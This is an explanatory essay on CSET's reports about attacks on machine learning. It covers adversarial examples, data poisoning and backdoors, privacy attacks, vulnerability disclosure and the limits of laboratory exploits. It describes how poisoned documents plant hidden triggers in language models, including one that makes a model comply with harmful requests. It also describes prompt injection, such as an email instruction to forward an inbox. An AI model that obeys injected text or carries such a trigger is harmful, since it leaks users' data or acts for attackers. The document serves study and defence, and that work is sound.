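# CSET's reports on attacks against machine learning as a national-security and cyber risk

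## The reports and the attacks they describe

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research organisation at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It opened in January 2019 to study how new technologies affect security, and it writes for policymakers, analysts and diplomats more than for engineers. In May 2020 CSET released a research agenda by Ben Buchanan, who directed its work on cybersecurity and AI. One of his questions was how to keep machine learning systems from being deceived or revealing secrets from their training data.

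Four later reports took up that question. They belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Andrew Lohn's *Hacking AI* (December 2020) is a primer on the main attacks. Lohn's *Poison in the Well* (June 2021) covers the data, models and code that developers share. *Securing AI* (March 2022), by Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman, covers the disclosure of flaws. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (April 2023), by Musser, Spring and colleagues, grew out of a workshop that CSET and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center held in July 2022. Its 17 authors include lawyers, academics, US government staff and employees of Microsoft, NVIDIA and DeepMind.

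A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which range from a few in a small model to hundreds of billions in a large one. In training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit the patterns in a body of data. In deployment, the model is part of a larger system, which may also contain sensors, fixed rules, other models and a person who can overrule the result. Musser and colleagues use "AI model" for the parameters alone and "AI system" for the whole. They define an AI vulnerability as a condition in either the model or the system that lets someone break the system's security policy.

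Security specialists sort harms under integrity, confidentiality and availability, and Lohn does the same for machine learning. An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong answers. An attack on confidentiality extracts information the owner meant to keep secret. An attack on availability slows the system or stops it. *Hacking AI* names availability attacks but does not discuss them, since researchers had paid them the least attention. Lohn does cite one, the "sponge example" of Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2020), an input that makes a model use far more time and energy than usual.

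### Evasion

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. To show how easy one is to make, Lohn gave a photograph of Healy Hall, a building on Georgetown's campus, to MobileNetV2, a small, freely available image classifier. The classifier labelled it "castle" with 85.8 percent confidence, a sensible label because it had no category for schools or universities. Lohn's program then made a series of pixel changes too small for a person to see, and the classifier labelled the altered picture "triceratops" with 99.9 percent confidence.

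The program ran on a graphics processor that Google lends out for free. Lohn wrote many versions in one afternoon. Each was at most 20 lines long and ran in about a second. The program could be that quick because Lohn had an exact copy of the model and never had to train one.

The method was projected gradient descent, for which Lohn cites Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It repeats one small step many times. A year earlier Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had written out the step for an attacker who wants one particular wrong label:

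$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\left\{\, x^{t} - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(x^{t}, y)\right) \right\}$$

$X$ is the original photograph, $x^{t}$ is the altered picture after $t$ steps, and $y$ is the label the attacker wants, here "triceratops". $J$ is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$. It is large when that probability is low and near zero when the probability is close to 1. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry for every pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The attacker moves every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, which is why the formula has a minus sign. Clip then limits each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the range that an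 image file allows.

The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the change hard to see. It limits how much any single value can change (an $\ell_\infty$ bound) but not how many values can change, and usually almost all of them do. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They judged that people see changes of up to 16 as slight noise, if they notice them at all. At that bound, their rule called for 20 steps.

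Mądry and colleagues began each run from a random point within the bound. They repeated the attack from 100,000 such points for each of five test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes their method as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

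Lohn explains that image classifiers are so exposed because every pixel is another input the attacker can adjust. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had expressed the same idea mathematically in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adding up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, and the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon \times m \times n$. The change in the score therefore grows with $n$, even though the change to each input stays tiny.

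A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs. In this example, the weights are invented and average 0.01, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing each value by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, can move the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. With ten inputs, the same change moves it by 0.001. The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If every weight had a size of 0.01 and the attacker raised or lowered each value at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically move by only about 0.04.

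Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 percent of ordinary images and 99 percent of altered ones, although the changes were large enough to see.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and reported that a network's output bends more along the direction of an attack than along a random direction, which is the opposite of what the linear account predicts. So the arithmetic explains why a linear model with many inputs is fragile, but it is only a loose guide to what happened inside MobileNetV2. Lohn's own point doesn't depend on linearity, since more inputs give an attacker more to manipulate in any kind of model.

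Evasion can be subtle or obvious. An attacker may limit the change per pixel, the number of changed pixels or the sum of all changes. An attacker may also set no limit and hold random squiggles up to a phone's face recognition. Lohn notes similar attacks on speech recognition, where small changes to a recording make the computer recognize words the attacker chose.

### Data poisoning and the shared resources

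Data poisoning alters the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Lohn imagines a manufacturer whose software learns from past demand which parts to order. An enemy alters the records to show that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, only half the usual amount of oil for tanks goes to Syria the next month. The pattern makes no sense to a person, which helps to hide it, but the model learns it like any other. The enemy can then cause a shortage of tank oil by ordering screws. An attacker can sometimes poison data without breaking into a database. For example, someone who plans to release malware can first circulate harmless code that resembles it, so that an antivirus program that learns from new code learns to treat both as safe.

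*Poison in the Well* is about how far such tampering could spread. Few developers build everything themselves. Lohn writes that Google's engineers cut the code of its translation product from 500,000 lines to 500 by moving to neural networks, but those 500 lines depend on TensorFlow, a library of 2.5 million lines. The report describes attacks on shared datasets, pretrained models and code libraries.

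ImageNet, the dominant dataset for high-resolution pictures, held over 14 million images labelled by hand. The crudest attack on such a dataset swaps labels, such as by labelling a fighter jet "passenger jet", and a check of the labels would catch it. "Poison frogs", an attack by Ali Shafahi and colleagues (2018), leaves every label correct. The attacker chooses a picture of an aeroplane for the model to misclassify later, then alters a picture of a frog almost invisibly until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the plane. A model that trains on the altered picture, still labelled "frog", learns to associate that region of its internal space with frogs, so it labels the plane a frog too.

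Pretrained models are models that others download and adapt with a little extra training, instead of training their own from scratch. Their users may never see the original training data, so poisoned data is even harder to find. Lohn's example comes from Keita Kurita, Paul Michel and Graham Neubig (2020), who built a hidden trigger into language models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Even after retraining on new data, the models behaved normally until a review contained an odd letter combination such as "cf" or "bb", which made them give the verdict the attacker had chosen. This kind of hidden behaviour, activated by a trigger, is called a backdoor.

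Code libraries have ordinary bugs as well as new kinds of flaw. TensorFlow's security page listed two vulnerabilities for 2019 and 34 for 2020. One flaw particular to machine learning arises when a library resizes images. The classifier Inception accepts only images of exactly 299 by 299 pixels, so a library must shrink larger ones. The simplest method keeps one source pixel for each pixel of the result. For an image of 2,990 by 2,990 pixels, it keeps every tenth pixel in each direction. An attacker who overwrites just those pixels, 1 percent of the image, controls everything the classifier receives.

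*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) introduced this downscaling attack. Lohn's *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) tested it against bilinear interpolation, a common default that blends four neighbouring source pixels into each pixel of the result. When an image is shrunk to a tenth of its width and height, this method uses only four of every 100 source pixels. Lohn hid 1,000 small pictures inside 1,000 large ones of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, changing about 9 percent of each large picture. The Inception classifier correctly identified the hidden picture 86.6 percent of the time, practically its normal accuracy, and the visible picture 0.2 percent of the time. A second classifier, VGG, shrinks its inputs to 224 by 224 pixels and did not recognise the hidden pictures at all, but its accuracy on the visible ones fell from 71.3 to 34.3 percent.

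Turning on antialiasing remedies this flaw by making the library average over a wider patch of source pixels. With it on, Inception again identified the visible picture 82.1 percent of the time, and identified the hidden one no more often than chance. The setting lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about two percentage points and made resizing large images much slower. In 2020, TensorFlow and OpenCV, another popular library, left it off by default.

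The downscaling attack is a slightly odd example of poisoning. Nobody has to corrupt the library, because the weakness is already in its default settings, and the attacker acts through the input, as in evasion. It belongs in the report because one careless default affects every system built on the library. In Musser and colleagues' terms, the vulnerability is in the AI system, not the AI model.

Lohn wrote in 2021 that a few altered data points could be enough to poison a model, but researchers had mostly measured poisoning of large language models as a share of the training data. That made the largest models look fairly safe, since an attacker would need to poison an enormous amount of text to reach a given share. In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute overturned this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant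 Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They wanted a model that would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

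The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 percent of the training text, or about 260 million tokens here. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that shapes a model's behaviour. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

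This strongly supports the argument of *Poison in the Well* on one point. The attacker's task does not grow as models get larger, but the pool of public text in which to plant documents does. How much harm would follow is less certain. Gibberish is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker, and the largest model in the experiment was small compared with the leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive later safety training.

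### Model extraction, membership inference and model inversion

For attacks on confidentiality it is enough to watch what goes into a model and what comes out. Lohn describes three.

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's behaviour by sending it many inputs, recording the output for each, and training a new model on these pairs until it behaves like the original. A few hundred or a few thousand queries can be enough to work out how some models operate. The owner loses a product that may have been expensive to build, but Lohn thinks the larger danger is that a copy makes other attacks easier. Projected gradient descent, for example, needs the gradient of the loss, which an attacker who can see only the model's outputs cannot compute directly. The attacker can easily compute it on a copy, and a picture that fools the copy will often fool the original.

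In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The attack works because models tend to be overconfident about examples they trained on. Lohn gives the example of a company that offers medical diagnoses from a questionnaire. The attacker enters John Doe's details and notes how confident the model is, then does the same for Jane Doe, whose symptoms are similar. If the model is much more confident about John, his record was probably in the training set and hers was not. The attacker must already know a good deal about John, so the attack mainly reveals that he was in the dataset. That can be sensitive in itself, for example if everyone in the dataset was a patient at a particular clinic. Deleting the original records after training does not help, because their influence remains in the parameters. The risk is greatest for models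 trained on little data, because each person has far more influence on the parameters in a dataset of five people than in one of millions.

Model inversion reconstructs what a model associates with an output, such as the face that goes with a name. The attacker usually starts with an image of random noise, makes a small change, and keeps the change if the model then rates the image as a little more likely to be the named person. The attacker then repeats the process. Lohn compares this to a police artist building up a sketch from a witness's reactions.

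The loop is similar to the one that produced the triceratops, but it starts from noise and sets no limit on the total change. This kind of search can end in a pattern that the model classifies as intended but that a person can't recognize. Yuheng Zhang and colleagues (2019), whom Lohn cites, addressed this by limiting the search to plausible faces that a second model, trained on public photographs, could generate. The resulting image reflects what the attacked model has learned about the person's general appearance, and may not match any photograph in the training data. An attacker might also use the method on a fraud detection model to infer what a customer tends to buy.

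### Prompt injection

The four reports largely predate prompt injection, the attack that now dominates discussion of language models. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. For example, when someone asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, one message might contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The July 2022 workshop took place four months before the release of ChatGPT, when few assistants of this kind were in use.

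Prompt injection is a form of evasion because it works through the input to a finished model, leaving the training data unchanged and requiring no break-in. Lohn's account of evasion already allowed for crude and obvious inputs, so it covers prompt injection even when the planted sentence is in plain view and takes no mathematics to write.

The fit is poorer for what the attack does. The Healy Hall picture changed the classifier's answer but left its task, identifying what the image showed, the same. A planted instruction changes the task itself. If an assistant can send messages or run programs, the instruction may make it leak an inbox or delete files, so one technique can damage confidentiality and availability as well as integrity. The victim also supplies the input, so the attacker only has to leave the text somewhere the assistant will read it. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning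 Primer*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, counts tampering with the sources a system consults as a form of data poisoning. But a page that a model fetches while answering is an input, not training data, and if it carries instructions, the attack is prompt injection.

SQL injection, an old attack on ordinary software, is a closer relative. An attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address, and a badly written program runs them. Lohn brought up this attack in the downscaling paper and suggested that machine learning would need its own version of the remedy, cleaning inputs before using them. Database software can keep commands and data apart because a programmer can mark in advance which is which. A language model, however, receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, with no reliable way to separate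 the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read.

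## Why flaws in models are harder to fix and disclose than flaws in software

Most software vulnerabilities begin as programming mistakes. A programmer can usually correct the mistake with a small change to the code, which the vendor sends to users as a patch. Lohn and Hoffman argued in 2022 that flaws in machine learning rarely follow this pattern, and that the rules for disclosing them would therefore have to change.

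### What counts as a vulnerability

Musser and colleagues define an AI vulnerability as a condition in the model or the wider system that lets someone break its security policy, whether that policy is explicit or implicit. They based the definition on a guide by the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. A programming mistake can create such a condition, but so can a design decision, an unexpected interaction between systems or a change in the surroundings.

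The definition covers flaws that nobody programmed, but whether something counts as a flaw depends on the policy. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera. The glasses make recognition harder, as an evasion attack would, but people wear them for ordinary reasons. If the camera unlocks a phone, the owner types a code instead and no harm follows. If the camera looks for people banned from a stadium, a banned person in sunglasses gets past it, whatever their reason for wearing them. Only the stadium's policy is violated, and when a policy is implicit, people can easily disagree about what violates it.

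The CVE programme, which maintains the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, generally lets the owner of a software product decide what counts as a vulnerability. But an AI product may have several owners. One organisation may own the base model and another the fine-tuned version, while a third holds a patent on the training algorithm.

### Why patches are rare

Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, also written for CSET, used a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies to explain the difficulty. If most of the wolves in the training pictures stand in snow and most of the huskies do not, the classifier learns to treat snow as a sign of a wolf. An attacker can add a snow-like pattern to a picture of a husky so that the classifier labels it a wolf. No line of code is wrong, because the training algorithm was meant to find patterns that predict the label, and snow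 did predict it. Developers cannot easily see that the model has learned this, and there are far too many possible inputs to test.

Removing a flawed association from a model usually means retraining it. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining can be expensive, can worsen performance on ordinary inputs and rarely guarantees that the model will have no new vulnerabilities. Even defining a patch is difficult, since a model can meet some formal definitions and still contain the flaw. Flaws in the software around a model are often easier to fix. For example, changing a library setting removes one flaw in image resizing. Lohn compared flaws in models to flaws in hardware. Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, took a long time to fix, and the fixes made computers slower.

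Retraining a model can be too expensive even when it would fix the flaw. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, then its best-known language model, and could have corrected the dataset and trained the model again. It decided that the bug was not critical enough to justify the expense, which Lohn and Hoffman put at $4.6 million, using an estimate from Lambda, a company that rents out computing power. They describe no attack that used the bug, so the case does not show how OpenAI would have treated a serious security flaw.

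### What a partial fix costs

Lohn and Hoffman cite the winning entry in a competition to defend image classifiers as evidence that partial fixes reduce accuracy. They write that its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, that it needed additional training on over a billion images, and that altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. The figures come from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), where they apply to more than one network.

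Xie and colleagues used adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify altered pictures correctly. Before each update to the network's parameters, they altered the pictures by running 30 steps of projected gradient descent against the current network, changing each pixel value by up to 16 on a 0-to-255 scale. The network then trained only on the altered pictures. The extra steps multiplied the computation by about 30. Because small changes to the pixels grow as they pass through the layers, the team also added denoising filters, which smooth the network's internal representation of a picture.

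The table gives the percentage of pictures that two of their networks classified correctly. In the last column, the attacker knew the whole network and took 2,000 steps.

| Network | Unaltered pictures, ordinary training | Unaltered pictures, adversarial training | Attacked pictures, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.91 | 62.32 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 79.08 | 65.30 | 42.6 |

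The fall from 79 to 62 percent was for the plain ResNet-152, which the team used only for comparison. The competition winner was a ResNeXt-101 with denoising throughout. It faced 48 unknown attackers, who could change each pixel value by up to 32, and a picture counted as a success only if the model classified every attacker's version correctly. It succeeded on 50.6 percent of the pictures, so it failed slightly less than half the time. Against an attacker who knew the whole network and took 100 steps, it succeeded on 40.4 percent, which does fit Lohn and Hoffman's description.

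Some of those failures were not caused by the attack, because the ResNet-152 with denoising already misclassified about 35 percent of unaltered pictures. The 2,000-step attack raised the error rate to about 57 percent, which means it caused errors on roughly a third of the pictures the model would otherwise have classified correctly. However, the attacker was trying to produce one randomly chosen label for each picture, and producing just any wrong label would have been easier.

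The billion images were probably altered versions of existing pictures. The ImageNet set used here has about 1.28 million pictures, and the networks went through it 110 times, which makes about 140 million altered pictures. Each one took 30 steps, so the program produced over four billion intermediate versions.

The corrected figures still support the argument that defence has a large drawback, since adversarial training lowered these networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures by 14 to 17 percentage points. It also made them much harder to fool. The previous year's winner scored only 0.04 percent against five attackers under the same all-or-nothing rule, while the plain ResNet-152 with adversarial training scored 43.1 percent. Adversarial training is therefore a useful mitigation, meaning that it makes exploitation rarer but leaves the vulnerability in place.

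Lohn adds that a defence against attacks that are small by one measure of change may fail against attacks that are small by another. If an attacker changes every value by 0.01 in a picture with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, both the maximum and the average change are 0.01. If the attacker instead changes 15 values from 0 to 1, the maximum change is 1 but the average is about 0.0001. A defence designed for small average changes may miss the first attack, and one designed for small maximum changes may miss the second.

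A defence can also create another vulnerability. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank in a picture but easier to make a tank appear where there is none. New defences have often failed quickly. Hoffman cites a February 2020 study in which researchers defeated 13 defences that other teams had presented at leading conferences, although those teams had tested each one against repeated attacks.

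Differential privacy, a defence against membership inference, is a partial exception because it offers a mathematical guarantee. It adds randomness to training to limit how much one person's record can affect the result. At a strict setting of 0.1, including the record can make any result at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105, times as likely as without it. An attacker who studies the finished model can therefore learn very little about whether the record was there. Lohn notes that most such methods reduced performance, so few developers used them in 2020. The methods also protect only individuals, so if everyone in a medical dataset has the same disease, the model can still reveal that.

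### Accuracy against robustness

Hoffman's report examines what the trade-off between accuracy and robustness means for cyber defence. An accurate system gives the right answer on ordinary inputs, and a robust one keeps doing so when someone tries to deceive it. The two goals conflict because patterns that can mislead a system often also help it classify ordinary inputs. For example, a classifier that learns to ignore snow is harder to fool, but it loses a clue that helped it recognise wolves.

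Whether to give up accuracy for robustness usually depends on how likely an attack is. Hoffman imagines a choice between a self-driving car that crashes once in a million miles and one that crashes once in a hundred thousand but is harder to deceive. If attacks are unlikely, the first car is the better choice.

Flaws in antivirus models are hard to fix because attackers produce both the ordinary inputs and the deceptive ones. A model might catch 99 percent of malware and still miss malware disguised to fool it. Training it on disguised samples can make it worse at catching other malware. Researchers found that the model in one commercial antivirus product strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When they attached those sequences to malware, the product classified it as harmless.

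One remedy is a "monotonic" classifier, which learns only the signs that a file is malicious. Adding material to a file cannot lower its suspicion score, so attackers can't hide malware by padding it with harmless-looking content. Other disguises may still succeed, and the classifier is less accurate overall. Hoffman reports that Microsoft's antivirus service used three of these models alongside other defences. Using several models does not guarantee safety, since models with different training can still learn the same misleading pattern.

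### Disclosure without a patch

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public later, assumes that the vendor will use the time to make a patch. For machine learning, Lohn and Hoffman wanted to put mitigations ahead of patches. A finder might recommend a second sensor, a check on inputs or a safer way of collecting training data. They also wanted finders to inform users and their security teams, who would have to decide how much risk to accept. A phone owner, for instance, can turn off face unlocking or keep sensitive data elsewhere.

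Existing policy could leave such users unaware of flaws. Lohn and Hoffman point to the British government, which does not disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design". It reasons that fixing one flaw does not make such a product safer, because others remain. If officials applied this reasoning to machine learning, they could withhold flaws in a very large number of systems.

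Some flaws may exist in only one user's model. A phone that keeps adapting to its owner's face may accept a deceptive picture that another phone of the same type rejects. With ordinary software, a security team can find vulnerable machines by checking version numbers and verify a patch against a digital fingerprint that the vendor publishes. Neither method works well when every copy of a model is slightly different. Partly for this reason, Lohn and Hoffman wanted disclosures to include proof-of-concept exploits, which a team could run against its own copy.

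At the 2022 workshop, participants disagreed about whether an unpatchable flaw calls for more secrecy or less. One argued for more secrecy, because publishing a flaw that nobody can patch helps attackers. Another replied that users need to know about such flaws to protect themselves. On this view, the main reason for a period of secrecy is to encourage the vendor to produce a patch, so there is less reason for it when no patch is coming. Participants reached no consensus on whether or how to change the disclosure process.

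The second argument depends on what users can do with the information. It is strong for a phone owner who can turn off face unlocking, but weaker for a person whose bank uses a flawed fraud detector. Musser and colleagues add that machine learning engineers often use "patching", "remediation" and "mitigation" interchangeably, which confuses the debate. Remediation also includes taking a system out of service, so a flaw that can't be patched can sometimes still be removed.

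### Stretching the old process or building a new one

Most workshop participants thought that existing security processes could cover AI vulnerabilities. Their first three recommendations follow from this:

- Organisations should manage security risks throughout an AI system's life, including the decision whether to take a vulnerable system offline or keep it running with mitigations (1.1).
- Researchers, security staff and AI companies should experiment with extending CVE, severity scores and coordinated disclosure to AI, and companies should not hand the work to existing security teams without extra training and resources (1.2).
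- Specialists in adversarial machine learning should consult researchers who study bias and robustness, since they know how poor data and design choices lead to harm (1.3).

In a 2021 working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, James Dempsey, one of the workshop's organisers, and Andrew Grotto had already proposed applying disclosure policy to AI. CERT/CC, the centre behind the disclosure guide, drew up a list of disclosure challenges for internet-connected devices and later concluded that many of them also apply to AI and other new networked systems.

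*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued for a disclosure process separate from the one used for software. People expect a model to make some mistakes, so one missed spam email shows very little, but an easy way to get past the filter matters a great deal. Many serious complaints, such as bias against a group of people, are not security vulnerabilities. The paper therefore proposed reporting "flaws", which it defined as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope.

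Under the proposal, the vendor publishes a model card, a document that states what the system is for and its known limits. For a malware detector, the vendor might promise a false alarm rate of 0.001. Someone who finds a flaw submits inputs and outputs that contradict the card. If the vendor rejects the report, that person can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data. Software then repeats the test on later versions, because a flaw can come back after retraining.

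A good model card would settle the sunglasses case by stating whether the camera should recognise people wearing sunglasses. But vendors write the cards and could promise very little. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by widening the scope when many people adopt a use the vendor did not plan for. Their proposal is most persuasive for bias and other harms outside security. The existing definition already works for attacks that leak data or take control of a system.

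### What vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found no reporting channel at 36 percent of the vendors, and only 18 percent mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI vulnerability. Jailbreaking means persuading a model to ignore its safety rules, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

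| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to protected data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept a flaw when it caused a familiar security failure, such as one customer reading another's data. This supports the workshop's view that existing processes can be extended to AI flaws. But those processes have limits, since most of the policies that mentioned jailbreaking or hallucination excluded them. The written policies also don't fully reflect practice, because a vendor whose policy never mentions AI may still accept a report under its general rules.

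The processes for reporting AI flaws are also poorly connected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to many recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, one recipient is the platform that CERT/CC already uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. The form therefore extends the existing process for software, as the workshop recommended.

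### Language models and the 2022 description

Lohn and Hoffman's account of patching still fits language models in one important respect, because vendors cannot reliably remove flaws from the model itself. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google concedes in its policy that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. Both companies were explaining why their reward programmes exclude certain reports, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty. Still, few vendors would choose to advertise flaws in their products that they cannot fix. Anthropic, by contrast, expanded its reward programme to cover ways around its models' safeguards, which helps it improve mitigations.

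The GPT-3 example is more dated. Developers can now adjust a model's behaviour with fine-tuning, which is much cheaper than retraining it from scratch, and Cattell and colleagues note that a hosted model may change from day to day. A vendor can therefore respond to flaws more often than the $4.6 million figure suggests, but has no guarantee that a flaw is gone.

Many people share the same hosted chatbot model, so the idea that a flaw may belong to one user's model also fits chatbots poorly. Longpre (2025), in *Position*, notes that jailbreaks and other flaws can carry over from one company's system to another's. Vendors also keep more of the responsibility than Lohn and Hoffman expected, because they can apply a mitigation to a shared model for everyone at once. But users often cannot tell which version they are using or check whether a fix worked.

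Vendors can patch some flaws in the software around a language model. Cursor, for example, patched a flaw in its AI programming assistant that had let a prompt injection run arbitrary code. A vendor can block that kind of damage by restricting what an assistant may do without the user's approval, even if the model still follows the injected instruction.

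## How the reports weigh laboratory attacks against real threats

CSET's reports rely mostly on laboratory demonstrations. Between 2020 and 2023, their authors became more cautious about what these demonstrations show about real attackers.

### The argument that attacks will become common

In *Hacking AI*, Lohn predicted that attacks on machine learning would probably become common. The argument has three premises:

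1. Attacks are easy. The Healy Hall attack took at most 20 lines of code and about a second to run, and anyone can download similar tools.
2. All machine learning models are susceptible to some kind of attack.
3. Defences are weak.

These premises concern what attackers can do, but the conclusion also depends on what they stand to gain. As evidence of motive, Lohn notes that attackers have often exploited flaws in other software. Motives still vary by target, since few people have much reason to attack a film recommendation system but hostile states have strong reasons to attack a military one.

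Lohn's caveats weaken the claim that attacks are easy, because an attack may be hard to carry out even when its code is easy to write. The Healy Hall program had an exact copy of the classifier it attacked, which Lohn compares to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of the same type. An attacker who sent the altered picture to an unknown classifier would have a good chance of causing some mistake, but would find it harder to get the answer "triceratops". Someone who poisons data may have to spend a long time training a model to check that the poison works. The attacker must then get the altered input or poisoned data to the victim, which is harder in some cases than in others.

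Fooling a model also does not always make the whole system fail. In a well-known example, a sticker on a stop sign makes a self-driving car's vision model read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The attack causes a crash only if the car then drives into traffic. Lohn points out that the car may still stop because its laser or radar detects crossing vehicles, because other cars have stopped, or because a rule forbids it to cross a blind intersection at high speed. A person in the car may also take over. These system-level defences can keep the risk low even though the vision model is still vulnerable.

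Real systems may lack such defences. In 2019 researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, demonstrated three attacks on Tesla cars, two of them against machine learning components. One used a small sticker on the road to make a moving car swerve. This demonstration affected the whole car's behaviour, not just a classifier's output.

### Precedents from ordinary software

*Poison in the Well* supports its warning with examples of attacks on the software supply chain, in which an attacker corrupts a product before it reaches its users. Russian hackers broke into many American companies and government agencies this way in the SolarWinds operation. Lohn also describes an attack on Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment. The intruders added a password to Juniper's code. The password looked like debugging text, and nobody noticed it for two years.

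Attackers can sometimes get malicious code onto a computer without breaking in. Programmers download Python code from a public service called PyPI, and an attacker can upload a malicious package there with a name that resembles a popular one. Lohn counts at least 40 cases of this trick on PyPI between 2017 and 2020. One attacker's packages got over half a million downloads. In 2016 an undergraduate used the same trick to get code onto 23 US government accounts and two military ones.

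These cases show that criminals and governments attack shared software, and machine learning developers use the same channels. TensorFlow was downloaded about four million times a month from PyPI alone in early 2021. A malicious package can therefore compromise a machine learning project without attacking the model itself.

The cases do not show that attackers will corrupt datasets or pretrained models. An attacker who can run code on a developer's computer may not need a hidden trigger in a classifier. The jump in TensorFlow's security advisories, to 34 in 2020, does not show it either, because an advisory records a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it. The jump may also mean that more people were looking for flaws. Lohn writes that the risks are probably significant but that their exact seriousness is hard to know.

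### Why laboratory exploits often fail in practice

By 2022 Lohn and Hoffman had concluded that exploits for machine learning were brittle, often failed, and had caused less disruption in the real world than laboratory results suggested. Researchers often assumed that the attacker already had access to the system, and they tended to ignore changing light, noise in data transmission and extra sensors. A proof-of-concept exploit in ordinary computer security usually shows that an attack works under some favourable conditions, but in machine learning it often shows only that the attack is not impossible.

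Lohn and Hoffman's example is a mobile missile launcher with a painted pattern that hides it from an image recognition system. The pattern must work for as long as the camera is watching, and a single frame from a badly shaded angle can reveal the launcher. Suppose that the pattern fools the system in 95 percent of frames and that each frame is independent of the others. The chance that it survives 100 frames is

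$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6 percent. To have an even chance of surviving, the pattern would have to work in about 99.3 percent of frames.

Consecutive real frames show almost the same view, so they are not independent. If the 100 frames amounted to only five independent views, the launcher would escape detection about 77 percent of the time. A system that raises an alarm after one suspicious frame may also produce many false alarms, so its operators might require ten. Under that rule, even if all 100 frames were independent, the launcher would go unreported about 97 percent of the time. A high success rate on single pictures can therefore be misleading, but camouflage may still work.

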